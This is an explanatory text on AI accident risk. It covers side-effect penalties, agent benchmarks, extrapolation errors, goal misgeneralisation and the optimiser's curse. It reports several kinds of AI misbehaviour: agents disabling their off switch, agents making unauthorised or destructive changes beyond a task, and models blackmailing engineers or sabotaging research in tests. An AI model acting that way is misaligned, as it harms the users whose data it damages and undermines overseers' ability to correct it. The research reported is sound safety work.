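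The simplest choice of $d$ is how hard it would be to return to the baseline. The trouble is that any irreversible act then earns the maximum penalty, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing more by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability avoids this by considering every state the agent could have reached. Let $R(x;y)$ be the reachability of state $y$ from state $x$, which is 1 if the agent can certainly get there and 0 if it cannot. (A discounted version gives lower values to states that take longer to reach.) The penalty is the average loss of reachability over the set $S$ of all states:

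$$d_{RR}(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\, 0\big)$$

For example, a room with ten positions for a robot and two vases, each intact or broken, has 10 × 2 × 2 = 40 states. The robot can reach all 40 while both vases are intact, but only 20 after it breaks one and 10 after it breaks both, so the penalties are 0.5 and 0.75. With $\beta = 10$, a single deduction for one broken vase would be 5 points, which outweighs a point gained from a shortcut.

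Attainable utility preservation, a method from Alexander Turner and colleagues, replaces reachable states with a set of auxiliary goals. These need not be what people want. The hope is that an action with large effects on many different goals probably has a large effect on the real one as well. In the form that Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, give, the agent maximises

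$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,a_0)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,a_0)}$$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the most future reward the agent could collect under auxiliary goal $i$ after taking action $a$, and $a_0$ is doing nothing. The denominator keeps the units of the auxiliary goals from affecting the penalty, and $\lambda$ scales the penalty. If the agent could earn 10 points on each of two goals after doing nothing, and an action cuts the first to 4 without affecting the second, the penalty is $(6/20)\lambda = 0.3\lambda$.

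This formula also penalises the agent for becoming more able to achieve a goal. A penalty on losses alone would give the agent no reason to leave its off switch working, because disabling the switch lets it reach more states. Krakovna and colleagues found this in one of their experiments. When they compared the world with what would have happened had the agent done nothing, agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for all changes did not. However, penalising gains also discourages changes that people would welcome.

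### Sushi, vases and the choice of baseline

The baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure of deviation. Krakovna and colleagues compared three.

| Baseline | Comparison state | Characteristic failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting state | The world when the agent began | Interference: the agent stops other people's changes |
| Inaction | The world if the agent had never acted | Offsetting: the agent undoes its own good work |
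| Stepwise inaction | The world if the agent had skipped only its latest action | The agent pays nothing for harm that inaction would also have caused |

They tested these with a simple learning agent in gridworlds, which are tiny simulated rooms made of squares. They averaged the scores over 20 runs, where 1 meant ideal behaviour and 0 meant the behaviour they wanted to prevent.

In the sushi room, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Eating the sushi is irreversible. When the relative reachability and attainable utility penalties used the starting state as the baseline, both led the agent to take the dish off the belt before the person could eat it, for a score of 0. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

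In the vase room, the belt carries a vase that will smash at the far end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline is the world in which the agent never acted, and in that world the vase smashes. The agent therefore took the vase off, collected its points, and put the vase back on the belt to bring the world closer to that baseline. The discounted version of relative reachability scored 0 here, against 0.98 for an agent with no penalty. In both rooms, a penalty meant to make the agent safer led it to cause harm that it would mostly have avoided without the penalty.

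The penalties did help in a third room, where the shortest path to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. The agent with no penalty took that path and scored 0, while agents with relative reachability or attainable utility took a slightly longer path and scored close to 1 under every baseline. Across the three rooms, these two measures did best with the stepwise baseline, because it penalises each change only once, when the agent makes it. To catch delayed harm, such as the harm from placing a vase on a moving belt, Krakovna and colleagues had to simulate what would follow if the agent did nothing after its latest action, and compare that with what would have followed without that action.

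Stepwise inaction goes wrong when doing nothing would be disastrous. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car along a winding road. The car would crash if the agent did nothing, so the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in it. A ventilator has the same problem. The patient would die if it stopped, so a lesser injury may go unpenalised. This is a serious weakness because many of the systems that could cause a catastrophe are unsafe to leave idle.

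Another difficulty is choosing whose options to protect. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that attainable utility preservation protects the agent's own options. A robot that locked a family out of a room and kept the key could still do everything it could do before. The paper also contrasts its approach with that of Saisubramanian and colleagues, who learn a penalty from people's feedback but give priority to the task and reduce side effects only within an allowed loss of performance. If that allowance were 5%, the hospital's software could give up at most £100,000 of its £2 million saving to keep patients alive. The paper's own approach puts the limit on harm first and pursues other goals only within it.

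The penalties in their exact form also cannot handle anything much larger than a gridworld. Krakovna and colleagues computed reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator to predict the results of inaction. A mailbox with 1,000 messages, each either kept or deleted, has about 10<sup>301</sup> states. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) adds that these measures require an agent to observe the state of its environment, which it cannot fully do on the open internet. Overman and Bayati adapt the idea to language-model agents. They compare each proposed action with a cautious default, using scores from several overseers in place of the auxiliary goals.

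### What language-model agents change along the way

Unlike the robot in these models, a language-model agent was trained on a great deal of text about what people value. That text already conveys, for example, that deleting a stranger's files is bad, so the training might fill gaps in the agent's instructions. In 2026 several groups tested this by giving agents harmless requests and checking what else the agents changed.

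*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and listed in advance which changes each request authorised. A typical task asks for a reply to a customer's email about an outage. Some agents sent the reply and then also commented on a linked internal ticket without being asked. Agents made at least one unauthorised change in 15.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 5.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9% for Qwen 3.5 Plus, although the two models completed similar shares of their tasks. The rate was about twice as high when the relevant items were linked to one another, as in a recurring meeting, or were spread across several tools.

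Many of the unauthorised changes came from ambiguous requests, such as one to forward "Alice's Q3 Plan email" when two emails fit that description. The agents were told to ask in such cases, but they acted without asking 38.8% of the time. Overall, 12.8% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, but that figure is less informative than it looks because ambiguous tasks had no goal to fail, so every run on them counted as a success. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change. The benchmark records breaches of permission but not their severity, and some breaches, such as an unwanted comment on a ticket, may do no harm.

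The results for coding agents look far worse. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei et al., 2026) tested four strong agents on 150 small programming tasks in an isolated computer. The agents completed 95.1% of the tasks, but in 58.2% of all cases they completed the task and caused the particular harm the researchers were checking for. They completed only 37.0% of the tasks without causing that harm. The best agent, GPT-5.6-Sol, completed 44.7% without causing it.

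In one task, a user wanted a script that appends one file to another and can run more than once without adding the same text again. An agent met the second requirement by emptying the source file. The merged file was correct, but the user's original was gone. This was a side effect, since the user had never asked for a change to the source file, but it was also how the agent prevented a second merge. A side effect can therefore be part of a plan as well as a by-product. In another case, an agent told to avoid access problems for teammates made files writable by every user of the machine.

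These percentages are not everyday rates, because the benchmark consists of requests selected for leading to harm. Chen and colleagues had one model reword ordinary tasks, up to five times each, until another model completed the task and did harm. They then kept the 150 best examples out of 1,046. Reviewers judged 84% of a sample of 25 valid, meaning that the request was realistic, the harm unintended and the test for it correct. Requests that led weaker models to do harm also led stronger models to do harm, even though the stronger ones had played no part in the search, and the stronger models' care had not improved as much as their skill at the task.

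Other tests follow similar lines. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) rewords requests to agents that operate a computer's ordinary programs, aiming for instructions with both a safe and an unsafe reading. Chen and colleagues list four more benchmarks for coding agents:

- OverEager-Bench looks for actions outside the scope of a harmless request.
- SABER checks for damage to the project's files and other stored state.
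- UnderSpecBench uses vague instructions for running servers.
- ClashBench tests whether an agent will disrupt a job that is already running to complete its own.

All four, they report, also find a gap between completing a task and completing it safely.

This is good evidence that capable agents damage things their instructions leave out, but much weaker evidence for the extremes Russell describes. The script that emptied a file would not have done its task any better by emptying another, whereas the software in the nursing example improves its score with every minute it takes from the wards. None of these benchmarks gives an agent an open-ended score and measures how far the damage goes. They also involve no lives or money, so they cannot show whether agents would be more careful if the stakes were plainly higher.

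In a trial on 115 of the office tasks, instructions to seek confirmation cut unauthorised changes by 52 to 71% for three models, but the share of tasks completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Developers are also building cruder measures similar to the impact penalty into the software around the model. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes one guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse, and another that grants each action only the permissions it needs. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, lets the supplier of a tool label it "read-only" or "destructive". These labels are only advisory, so an agent can still use a tool marked "destructive" without asking for confirmation.

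## Extrapolation errors: how learned systems behave beyond their data

The nursing software's score was incomplete, but the software could calculate it exactly. Most systems have to estimate some of the quantities they use, with a model learned from examples. Such a system can cause harm even if its objective is complete. For example, a self-driving van whose model was trained on dry roads may underestimate its stopping distance on ice.

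A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it meets in use. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) studies covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the right answer to each input stays the same. Ice is an example, because icy roads were always slippery but the van had never driven on one. The right answers can also change. If the council makes a street one-way, the van sees the same street but should no longer turn into it.

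A system's own actions can also cause a shift. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) note in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent's data change whenever training changes its behaviour. Optimising systems are especially prone to this because searching for better options leads them away from the ones already tried.

### Inside and outside the data

If the van's examples cover speeds from 20 to 40 mph, a prediction for 30 mph is interpolation and a prediction for 80 mph is extrapolation. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) uses the standard extension of this idea to many inputs, in which a new point counts as interpolation if it lies in the convex hull of the training examples and as extrapolation if it lies outside. With two inputs, such as speed and temperature, each example is like a pin in a board,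 and the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around all the pins.

When a system has many inputs, almost every new point falls outside the convex hull of its training data. Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem about points drawn evenly from a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, a new point almost certainly falls inside the hull of $N$ earlier points if $N$ is above $2^{d/2}/d$, and almost certainly outside if $N$ is below it. This threshold is about 50 examples for 20 inputs but about 11 trillion for 100 inputs, and even a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs. Part of the reason is that high-dimensional objects have most of their volume near the surface, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. The outermost 5% of the radius contains about 10% of a disc's area but 99.4% of the volume of a 100-dimensional ball.

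Balestriero and colleagues found the same pattern in real data. They used a trained network to represent each photograph in ImageNet, a large public collection, as 512 numbers, then kept a random few of those numbers. When they kept 10, 90% of new photographs lay inside the hull of the million training photographs. The share dropped to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Image classifiers nevertheless do well on new photographs of this kind, so being outside the hull is not much of a warning. It seems more useful to ask whether training could have produced an input like this one at all. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, define extrapolation error in this way:

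$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{P}}\big[\ell(f(x), g(x))\big]$$

Here $f$ is the learned model, $g$ is the true function, and $\ell$ measures how bad a wrong answer is. $\mathcal{P}$ is a distribution over inputs that the training distribution could never produce. The size of the error therefore depends on which of these inputs the model receives, and nobody can measure it from the training data alone.

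Having many inputs is not always a handicap. *Into the danger zone* (2026) gives conditions under which a method can extrapolate stably. With a single input, the error within the range of the data can shrink exponentially fast, but the error of stable extrapolation shrinks much more slowly. With infinitely many inputs, the error within the range of the data already shrinks at one of these slower rates, so the slowdown from extrapolating is smaller. However, the method must be told in advance how strongly the function depends on each input.

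### Straight lines

Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. A network of these units computes a function made of a finite number of flat pieces. If the input keeps moving in one direction, it eventually reaches the last piece, and from there the prediction follows a straight line.

Xu and colleagues show that this happens much sooner than the argument suggests. They prove that along any direction from the origin, the slope of the prediction approaches a constant, and the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to one over the distance from the origin. The proof covers an idealised two-layer network that is infinitely wide and trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions followed almost perfectly straight lines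 as soon as the inputs moved outside the range of the training data.

Suppose the van's braking distance in metres is 0.015 times the square of its speed in miles per hour, and the training data stop at 40 mph. At 40 mph, the distance is 24 metres and is rising by 1.2 metres for each extra mile per hour. A network that continues at this slope predicts 72 metres at 80 mph. The van needs 96 metres, so it would start braking 24 metres too late.

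Straight-line extrapolation works if the true function is a straight line and the training data cover every direction. Xu and colleagues give the example of a collection of pictures in which camels appear only in deserts. A network trained on these pictures has no data in the direction of a camel on grass, so it may get the answer wrong however simple the true rule is. They also suggest building the curved part of the problem into the network or its inputs, which requires engineers to know the relevant physics already. If the engineers gave the van's network the square of the speed, the braking distance would be a straight line in that input and the network could extend it correctly.

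### Confidence far from the data

A classifier converts its scores for the possible answers into probabilities based on the gaps between them. If two scores follow straight lines with different slopes, the gap between them grows without limit. With two possible answers, a gap of 1 gives the leading answer a probability of 73%, a gap of 5 gives it 99.3%, and a gap of 10 gives it 99.995%. The network therefore assigns higher probability to its leading answer as inputs get further from the training data.

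Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a ReLU network gives high-confidence predictions far from its data in almost every direction. The proof requires only that no two answers' scores have identical slopes in the outer regions, which is nearly always true of a trained network. Having the network refuse to answer when its confidence is low therefore does not help with these inputs.

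The theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, such as a pressure reading from a malfunctioning plant. It does not directly apply to pictures, because pixel brightness has a maximum, but the problem still appears there in a milder form. Hein and colleagues trained a network to sort pictures into ten classes, including cars and birds. Its average confidence was 95% on new pictures of those classes, 80% on photographs of house numbers, and 83% on blurred random noise.

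They then trained the network to give low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise its confidence. Its confidence on ordinary noise fell to 10%, which is what guessing among ten classes should give, and its accuracy on normal pictures did not fall. Its confidence fell to 26% on house numbers but hardly changed on everyday photographs of other kinds of object, ending at 76%. The training had lowered confidence on inputs that looked nothing like the training pictures, which are probably not the inputs an operator most needs to worry about.

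### A default answer

More encouragingly, Kang and colleagues found that as inputs became less like the training data, networks' predictions often drifted towards one constant answer. This was close to the answer that would do best on the training data if the network had to ignore its input. For a network trained to predict a number by minimising squared error, that answer is the average of the training targets. The pattern held across eight datasets of images and text, with shifts such as blurring images or replacing photographs with sketches.

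One proposed explanation is that a trained network responds strongly only to patterns like those it has learned. An unfamiliar input matches these patterns poorly, so the signal weakens as it passes through the layers. The output then depends mostly on constants that the network adds at each layer whatever the input. Together, these constants produce roughly the answer that would be best if the network had to give the same one for every input.

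The exceptions included pictures deliberately altered to fool the network, which pushed its answers away from the constant. Speckled noise on photographs of faces had the same effect on a network that estimated people's ages. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, and Kang and colleagues suspect it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

These results are less contradictory than they seem because they concern different kinds of unfamiliar input. The results on straight lines and confidence apply to inputs that resemble the data in pattern but are much larger, while the drift towards a constant applies to inputs of ordinary size with an unfamiliar pattern. Hein and colleagues' network was less confident about noise than about real pictures, which fits the drift, but its 83% confidence on noise was still far above the 10% of a constant answer. An engineer could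 not safely rely on either tendency without testing the network in question on the particular shift.

Whether the constant answer is safe depends on what the network was trained to predict. In one test by Kang and colleagues, a system earned 1 point for naming a picture correctly, lost 4 for naming it wrongly, and got nothing for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, a blind guess scores an average of $0.1 \times 1 - 0.9 \times 4 = -3.5$ points. As the pictures got worse, the predictions of a network trained to predict the points for each option drifted towards −3.5 for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained on the same pictures to name the class, almost never abstained, because abstaining had never been the correct label.

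If a self-driving van's network predicts a suitable speed and the average in its training data was 50 mph, the van would tend to drive at about 50 mph on a road unlike any in that data. That speed may be unsafe there, because the average is a cautious prediction only if the training data or the scoring made it one.

Language models that answer questions must also either guess or abstain. Under Kang and colleagues' scoring, a guess scores better on average than abstaining only if it has more than an 80% chance of being right. If a right answer scores one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score zero, a guess with a 5% chance of being right scores 0.05 points on average, so training on that scoring rewards guessing over abstaining.

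### Learning from a fixed record

A prediction error does more damage when a system plans around it. Reinforcement learning normally relies on trial and error, but where trials are expensive or dangerous, developers may train an agent on a fixed record of what people or other programs did. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) showed how a mistaken estimate of an untried action's value can spread to the agent's estimates for actions that the record covers well.

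The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total future reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$. For each recorded step, where the action earned a reward $r$ and led to a new state $s'$, it calculates a target and moves its estimate part of the way there:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big)$$

The number $\gamma$ makes later rewards count slightly less, and $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The record supplies $r$ and $s'$, but the maximum covers every action available in the new state, including those nobody took there. For the untried actions, $Q$ is only an extrapolation.

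Suppose a chemical plant has a record of operators heating a vessel in stages. Heating a cold vessel makes it warm and earns a reward of 0. The operators then either hold the temperature, which finishes the batch and earns 5, or heat the vessel again, which makes it hot and earns 0. They always cool a hot vessel, which finishes the batch and earns 4. Heating a hot vessel would burst it and earn −100, but nobody has ever tried it, so the record contains no evidence of this. A network trained on the record happens to value heating a hot vessel at 20.

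With $\gamma = 0.9$, heating a warm vessel is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the agent should hold at warm and earn 5. Starting the heater is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If the agent begins with these correct values and $\alpha = 0.5$, its estimates change as follows.

| Passes through the record | Heat a hot vessel (untried) | Heat a warm vessel | Start the heater |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
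| 1 | 20 | 10.8 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 14.4 | 7.1 |
| 3 | 20 | 16.2 | 10.0 |
| Many | 20 | 18 | 16.2 |

After one pass, the agent rates heating a warm vessel above holding it, even though the record has plenty of data on both. After two passes, the error also affects its estimates for a cold vessel. If the plant put this agent in charge, it would heat the vessel until it burst, because it predicts that heating will produce an excellent batch. In a neural network, the estimate of 20 might itself rise, because an update that raises one estimate can also raise similar ones, and the estimates can grow without limit.

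Missing data are the simplest cause of extrapolation errors, but Fujimoto and colleagues name two more. First, the data may include an action with an uncertain result too few times to show how often it goes badly. Second, training fits the network most closely to whatever is common in the data, so it can be inaccurate about rarer actions that the new agent would choose often.

The main experiments used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to learn to hop. In one, two agents used the same algorithm and trained at the same time on the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot. The agent that didn't control it did far worse in every trial. In another, an agent trained on a million steps by an expert soon preferred actions the expert never took, because it overestimated their value. Training on a large, deliberately varied record did not solve the problem either.

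An agent that can act will often correct such a mistake, because it tries the overrated action and sees the result. Fujimoto and colleagues note that optimism can be useful in this case, since it makes the agent explore. An agent that learns only from a fixed record can't test its estimates this way, so the error persists. The error tends to be an overestimate because the agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, an effect related to the optimiser's curse. At the plant, the agent could correct its estimate only by bursting the vessel. Developers use fixed records where trials are dangerous, so these errors are most likely to go uncorrected in the settings where they can do the most harm.

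Fujimoto and colleagues' remedy is to let the agent choose only among actions that resemble those in the record. They prove that, in a world with finitely many states and no chance events, an agent restricted this way does at least as well as whoever produced the record when it starts from any state in the record. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested a version of this method on Atari video games, where it beat the earlier methods, and the best performers again had stable estimates. However, the restriction prevents the agent from discovering good actions unlike those in the record.

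### Losing the skill or keeping it for the wrong goal

The agent at the chemical plant had the right goal but was wrong about how to achieve it. A system can also remain capable in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal. Experiments by Langosco and colleagues on this distinction produced the CoinRun agents that ran past the coin. Ward and colleagues used these agents in their work on intent.

An agent whose capabilities have failed dies or gets stuck, while one whose goal has misgeneralised still jumps over the obstacles and avoids the monsters but heads for the end of the level instead of the coin. Langosco and colleagues make this distinction precise by comparing two explanations of an agent's path, that it was pursuing some goal or that it was following fixed habits that served no goal. If the goal explanation fits better and the agent still scores badly, its goal has misgeneralised.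 In a small grid, one agent walked reliably to where the target used to be, and the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that it was pursuing a goal. The probability was 0.07 for another agent, which had memorised a route and got lost when it started elsewhere.

This is different from reward hacking, because the CoinRun agent's reward was a good measure, given only for getting the coin, and the agent scored badly on it in the new levels. In training, getting the coin and going right earned the same reward, so the reward could not show which the agent had learned to do.

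Other experiments show how hard it is to predict what an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained one to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour had mattered more than shape. In another test, they found that two parts of a single agent had learned different wrong goals. When they made the wall at the end of the CoinRun levels passable, the part that estimates value gave its highest ratings to positions just in front of the wall, but the part that chooses actions sent the agent straight through it on all 114 occasions.

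More varied training helps a great deal. The training levels already varied in layout and obstacles, but not in the coin's position. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of levels, the agents became much better at going for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that training with coins scattered over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere. Another method, in *CoinRun* (2023), got agents to pursue the coin without any reward in the new levels, though they kept learning there. All these remedies are easier to apply if someone has noticed that the coin's position matters.

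Langosco and colleagues argue that misgeneralised goals may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can use its skills to reach arbitrarily bad states, whereas an incompetent one can cause only accidents. That may be right for an agent that could resist correction, but the controller of a reactor or a chemical plant can do immense harm through incompetence alone. The more general difference is probably that a wrong goal is harder to notice. A van that has lost its competence stops in the road or hits something, while a van with the wrong goal could deliver its vaccines smoothly to a depot that closed last year.

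### Alignment training beyond its examples

Training a language model to behave well raises the same problem, because the training cannot include every situation in which the model might behave badly. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers or sabotaged research in fictional test scenarios. They concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of conversations, whereas in the tests the model acted through software tools. In situations the safety training did not cover, the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

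This resembles the default answer that Kang and colleagues found, although the mechanism may be quite different. In both cases, a system far from its training data relies on a fallback, and the safety of that fallback depends on earlier data.

The obvious fix was to train the model on scenarios much like the tests. Kutasov and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this material it fell to about 1%. But this kind of training did not improve the results of separate audits that covered other kinds of misbehaviour, so it made the tests less useful as a warning while leaving much of the underlying problem in place.

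In a very different set of examples, the user faced an ethical dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on these examples matched the best test result with about 1/28 of the text, and led to better audit results than training on close copies of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on close copies, almost stopped blackmailing people in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them.

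Later evidence is mixed. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that alignment training often generalises badly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character frequently change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. By contrast, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents designed training to reduce ten known failures, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic cautions that such audits only approximate real misbehaviour, and that nobody tested whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks.

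These findings may be compatible because Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks already measure. A developer who can describe a failure that well can usually find varied examples of it. Lindsey is concerned with character in general, where nobody has a list of the situations to cover. If this explanation is right, alignment training is least dependable for failures that no one has thought of, and those failures matter most for accidents.

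### Asking for help

A system that cannot extrapolate safely could stop and ask for help, but this is safe only if doing nothing causes no harm or someone else can take over. A ventilator that stops, for example, can harm the patient unless someone takes over.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when asking for help is enough to prevent catastrophe. In their model, an agent meets a series of inputs and, for each one, either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. An action's payoff is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Learning theory usually requires only that the average mistake becomes small. That is too weak here, because an agent with a 99.9% chance of surviving each step has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps and almost no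 chance of surviving 10,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore require the total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to approach zero over time. They also require the agent to ask less and less often.

The paper first proves that, in general, an agent cannot reliably avoid catastrophe if it rarely asks its mentor for help. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, and the safe action in one section gives no information about the safe action in another. An agent that rarely asks therefore has to guess in most sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, the agent asks 1,000 times, and each wrong guess adds an average risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent guesses wrong about 450,000 times, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas the mentor would certainly have avoided it.

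The positive result also assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a class that the agent knows in advance and that is simple enough to learn by ordinary methods. The algorithm then only has to follow its best guess at the mentor's policy and ask for help when an input is too far from every case in which the mentor has shown it the proposed action. It also asks at random occasionally to keep learning. Because it relies on distance, it avoids the problem that Hein and colleagues found with relying on a network's own confidence.

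The other assumption is what Plaut and colleagues call local generalisation. What the mentor would do in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

Here $\mu$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, and $L$ limits how quickly safety can change with distance. The assumption fails wherever a tiny difference is decisive. A lorry one kilogram under a bridge's true breaking point is very similar to one a kilogram over, but only the heavier one breaks the bridge. The proof doesn't require the agent to know the right way to measure similarity, but some suitable measure has to exist and the algorithm's distances have to reflect it.

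The extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks both go to zero, but how fast depends heavily on the number of inputs, $n$. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra risk shrinks like $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ over $T$ steps, and the share of steps spent asking shrinks like $T^{-1/(4n+2)}$. With one input and a million steps, the agent asks about 10% of the time. With ten inputs it asks about 72% of the time, and it would need $10^{42}$ steps to reach 10%. The guarantee is valuable in principle, but a system with hundreds of inputs would need almost constant supervision unless it could reduce them to the few that matter.

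The guarantee also depends on the quality of the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications for which no reliably safe mentor exists. The mentor must also answer before the agent has to act, which rules out many fast systems. The model compares the agent with the mentor on the same series of inputs, so it does not cover an agent that gets a single attempt, can make irreversible moves into worse situations and must do a useful job. That case describes most of the agents that companies want to deploy, and Plaut and colleagues leave it as an open problem.

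Current language-model agents do not run this algorithm, and they are much less reliable at deciding when to ask. The office agents, for example, acted on ambiguous requests without asking.

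## Why optimisation favours overrated options

The agent at the chemical plant chose to heat a hot vessel because it had overrated that action. If it had underrated the action instead, which was just as likely, it would have left the heater alone and the mistake would have done no harm. Even when errors are random across options, a system that picks the option it rates highest is more likely to pick one it has overrated. The more options it compares, the more it tends to overrate the one it picks.

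### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the plant's software compares ten recipes for a batch, each of which would really yield 50 tonnes. The software's estimates are unbiased, but they contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 tonnes. The highest of the ten estimates will be 53.1 tonnes on average, so if the software picks the recipe with the highest estimate, the plant should expect to fall 3.1 tonnes short of its forecast.

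Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name: the option with the highest estimated value tends to be worth less than estimated. For $n$ equally good options with independent normal errors of standard deviation $s$, the average overestimate of the winner is

$$s\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\; n\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\varphi(z)\,dz$$

where $\varphi(z)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $z$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the area to its left.

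| Options compared | Average overestimate of the winner | The plant's average forecast (true yield 50) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.85$s$ | 51.7 |
| 10 | 1.54$s$ | 53.1 |
| 100 | 2.51$s$ | 55.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.24$s$ | 56.5 |

A short proof in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) shows that the curse does not depend on the bell curve or on the options being equally good. The recipe the software picks has an estimate at least as high as the truly best recipe's, and a true value no higher. The software therefore overestimates its pick by at least as much as it overestimates the best recipe. Its error on the best recipe averages zero, so its error on the pick averages at least zero.

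Real differences between the options weaken the curse, because the option with the highest estimate is then more likely to be the best one. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time, and the average overestimate falls from 0.85$s$ to 0.54$s$. The original paper gave 0.22$s$, but Smith and Winkler (2007) traced that figure to a mistake in their simulation. Errors that all the options share also do less damage. If the software overestimates the purity of a raw material that every recipe uses, all the estimates rise and the ranking hardly changes.

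### From disappointment to disaster

The standard remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average. If the true yields of recipes have mean $m$ and standard deviation $\tau$, and both they and the errors are normal, the best guess at a recipe's true yield is

$$m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2}\,(\text{estimate} - m)$$

If every estimate is equally noisy, shrinking lowers the winner's forecast without changing which recipe wins. The choice can change when some estimates are noisier than others. Let $m$ be 50 and $\tau$ be 2. The software estimates a familiar recipe at 54 tonnes with an error of 1, and an unusual one at 57 tonnes with an error of 4. Shrinking cuts the first to 53.2 and the second to 51.4, so the plant should use the familiar recipe. Smith and Winkler showed that ranking options by these corrected values removes the curse. Ben-Haim points out that this requires knowing the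 two distributions.

Even without the correction, this kind of error leads only to yields that are lower than expected. Suppose $\tau$ and $s$ are both 2, so that each extra tonne in an estimate means half a tonne more real yield on average. If the plant picks the recipe with the highest estimate out of ten, the estimate averages 54.4 tonnes and the real yield averages 52.2. If it picks from 1,000, the averages are 59.2 and 54.6. The shortfall grows from 2.2 to 4.6 tonnes, but the plant still gets a higher yield by considering more recipes.

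A wider search makes things worse only if something else also goes wrong. The search may reach options unlike any in the data, where the errors are larger and no longer average out. A few errors may be enormous. Or the estimate may leave out a large loss that some options carry. Suppose ten recipes in 10,000 would burst the vessel because they run very hot, and hot recipes also have the highest yields. A recipe picked at random would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of bursting the vessel, whereas software that maximises yield might pick one that does every time, even if its yield estimates were perfect.

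### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularised the best-known version of his law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

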